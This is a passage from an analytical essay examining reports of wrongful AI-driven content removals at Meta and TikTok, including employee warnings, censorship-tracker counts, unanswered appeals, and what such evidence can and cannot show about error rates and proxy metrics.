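On November 25, 2026, The Guardian published warnings from several anonymous Meta employees. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, they said layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. One employee had tried to report a problem to a particular team and found that the team no longer existed. The employees said the AI handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed content that should have stayed up. They warned that one fault can affect more users because software works faster than people. They also said it had become much harder to reach someone who could reverse a mistake, even for users who knew an employee.

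These accounts are useful evidence about staffing and appeals, which employees can observe directly, but weaker evidence about error rates, because the employees gave no measurements. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the moderation system combines language models with older algorithms and that even staff find it hard to trace the cause of some decisions. Some employees did not rule out political influence on the algorithms but said it would be hard to verify. Meta denied enforcing its rules selectively by political affiliation.

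The Guardian also cited counts from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in 2025 and, according to Infobae, 514 in the first half of 2026, about two and a half times as many. Infobae, citing Tech Times's description of the group's report, says the group counted 657 cases across all platforms in 44 countries in those six months. The 210 cases are usually compared with this larger total, as if all 657 involved Meta.

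This increase does not show that Meta's error rate rose. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the 2025 count covers removals and severe restrictions that affected groups concerned with gender, health and justice. The count can rise because Meta bans more of these groups, because more of them report their bans, or because the organisation looks at more countries and subjects. Some of the removals may have been correct or required by law. Meta said that most of its account removals in Brazil before the 2026 presidential runoff complied with court orders or election rules. Like Human Rights Watch's collection of cases from 2023, the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

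The collected cases are more informative about appeals. Repro Uncensored documented a response to only 98 of 296 reported appeals, and it isn't known whether a person wrote those responses. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a similar problem in cases that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh collected from 2021 to 2025. Nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that the group submitted for users received no response. Neither sample is random, but if even organisations that specialise in such complaints often get no answer, a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that bans are accurate.

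### TikTok's removal of a fact-checking video

TikTok's appeals process, like Meta's, failed to correct a plain mistake. In 2026 TikTok removed a video by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact of a fact checker giving advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), TikTok's automated systems had flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour". Full Fact appealed and lost. TikTok withdrew the strike on the charity's account only after Full Fact completed a quiz about the rules, and the video stayed down. After Full Fact published its complaint on April 2, TikTok reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error.

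Full Fact contrasts its experience with a claim it attributes to TikTok that the platform removes 99.3% of violating content. Taken literally, that figure would be recall, but it may instead be a proactive rate, the share of removed content that was taken down before anyone reported it. The removal of Full Fact's video would not count as an error under either measure.

The mistake might also not show up in an overturn rate. The charity lost its formal appeal, then had the strike withdrawn by passing a quiz, which did not establish that the strike was wrong. Unless TikTok also counted the later reinstatement, the removal would appear as correct in its appeals figures.

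### Errors without a known cause

The evidence shows that Meta and TikTok made serious mistakes and that their appeals sometimes failed to correct them, but not that either company made these mistakes by trying to improve a proxy. No source links the bans to a target for removals, prevalence or response time. Saving money may have been a reason for replacing reviewers, as the Financial Times' sources say, but a company that accepts worse decisions to cut costs is making a trade-off rather than mistaking a measure for its goal.

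The timing also makes the language models an unlikely cause of many of the complaints. Wrongful bans were already in the news in 2025, and Meta attributes all five of the Times' cases to older tools. During 2025 the company was trying to reduce mistaken removals of posts, so a general push for lower prevalence is a less likely explanation. But it kept searching proactively for the most severe violations, including child exploitation. It could therefore have become more accurate about ordinary posts but not about the accusations that do the most damage.

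The 13% figure could still become a harmful proxy if Meta uses it to decide when software should replace people. A model could score well by avoiding many small mistakes even if it made more grave ones. According to heise online, some people inside Meta already consider the company's performance measures insufficient, which Meta disputes. Meta could check for this problem by having people re-examine random samples of bans for a single violation from before and after March 2026. The reviewers would need to see the login records as well as the posts, or they would count Rodney's ban as correct.
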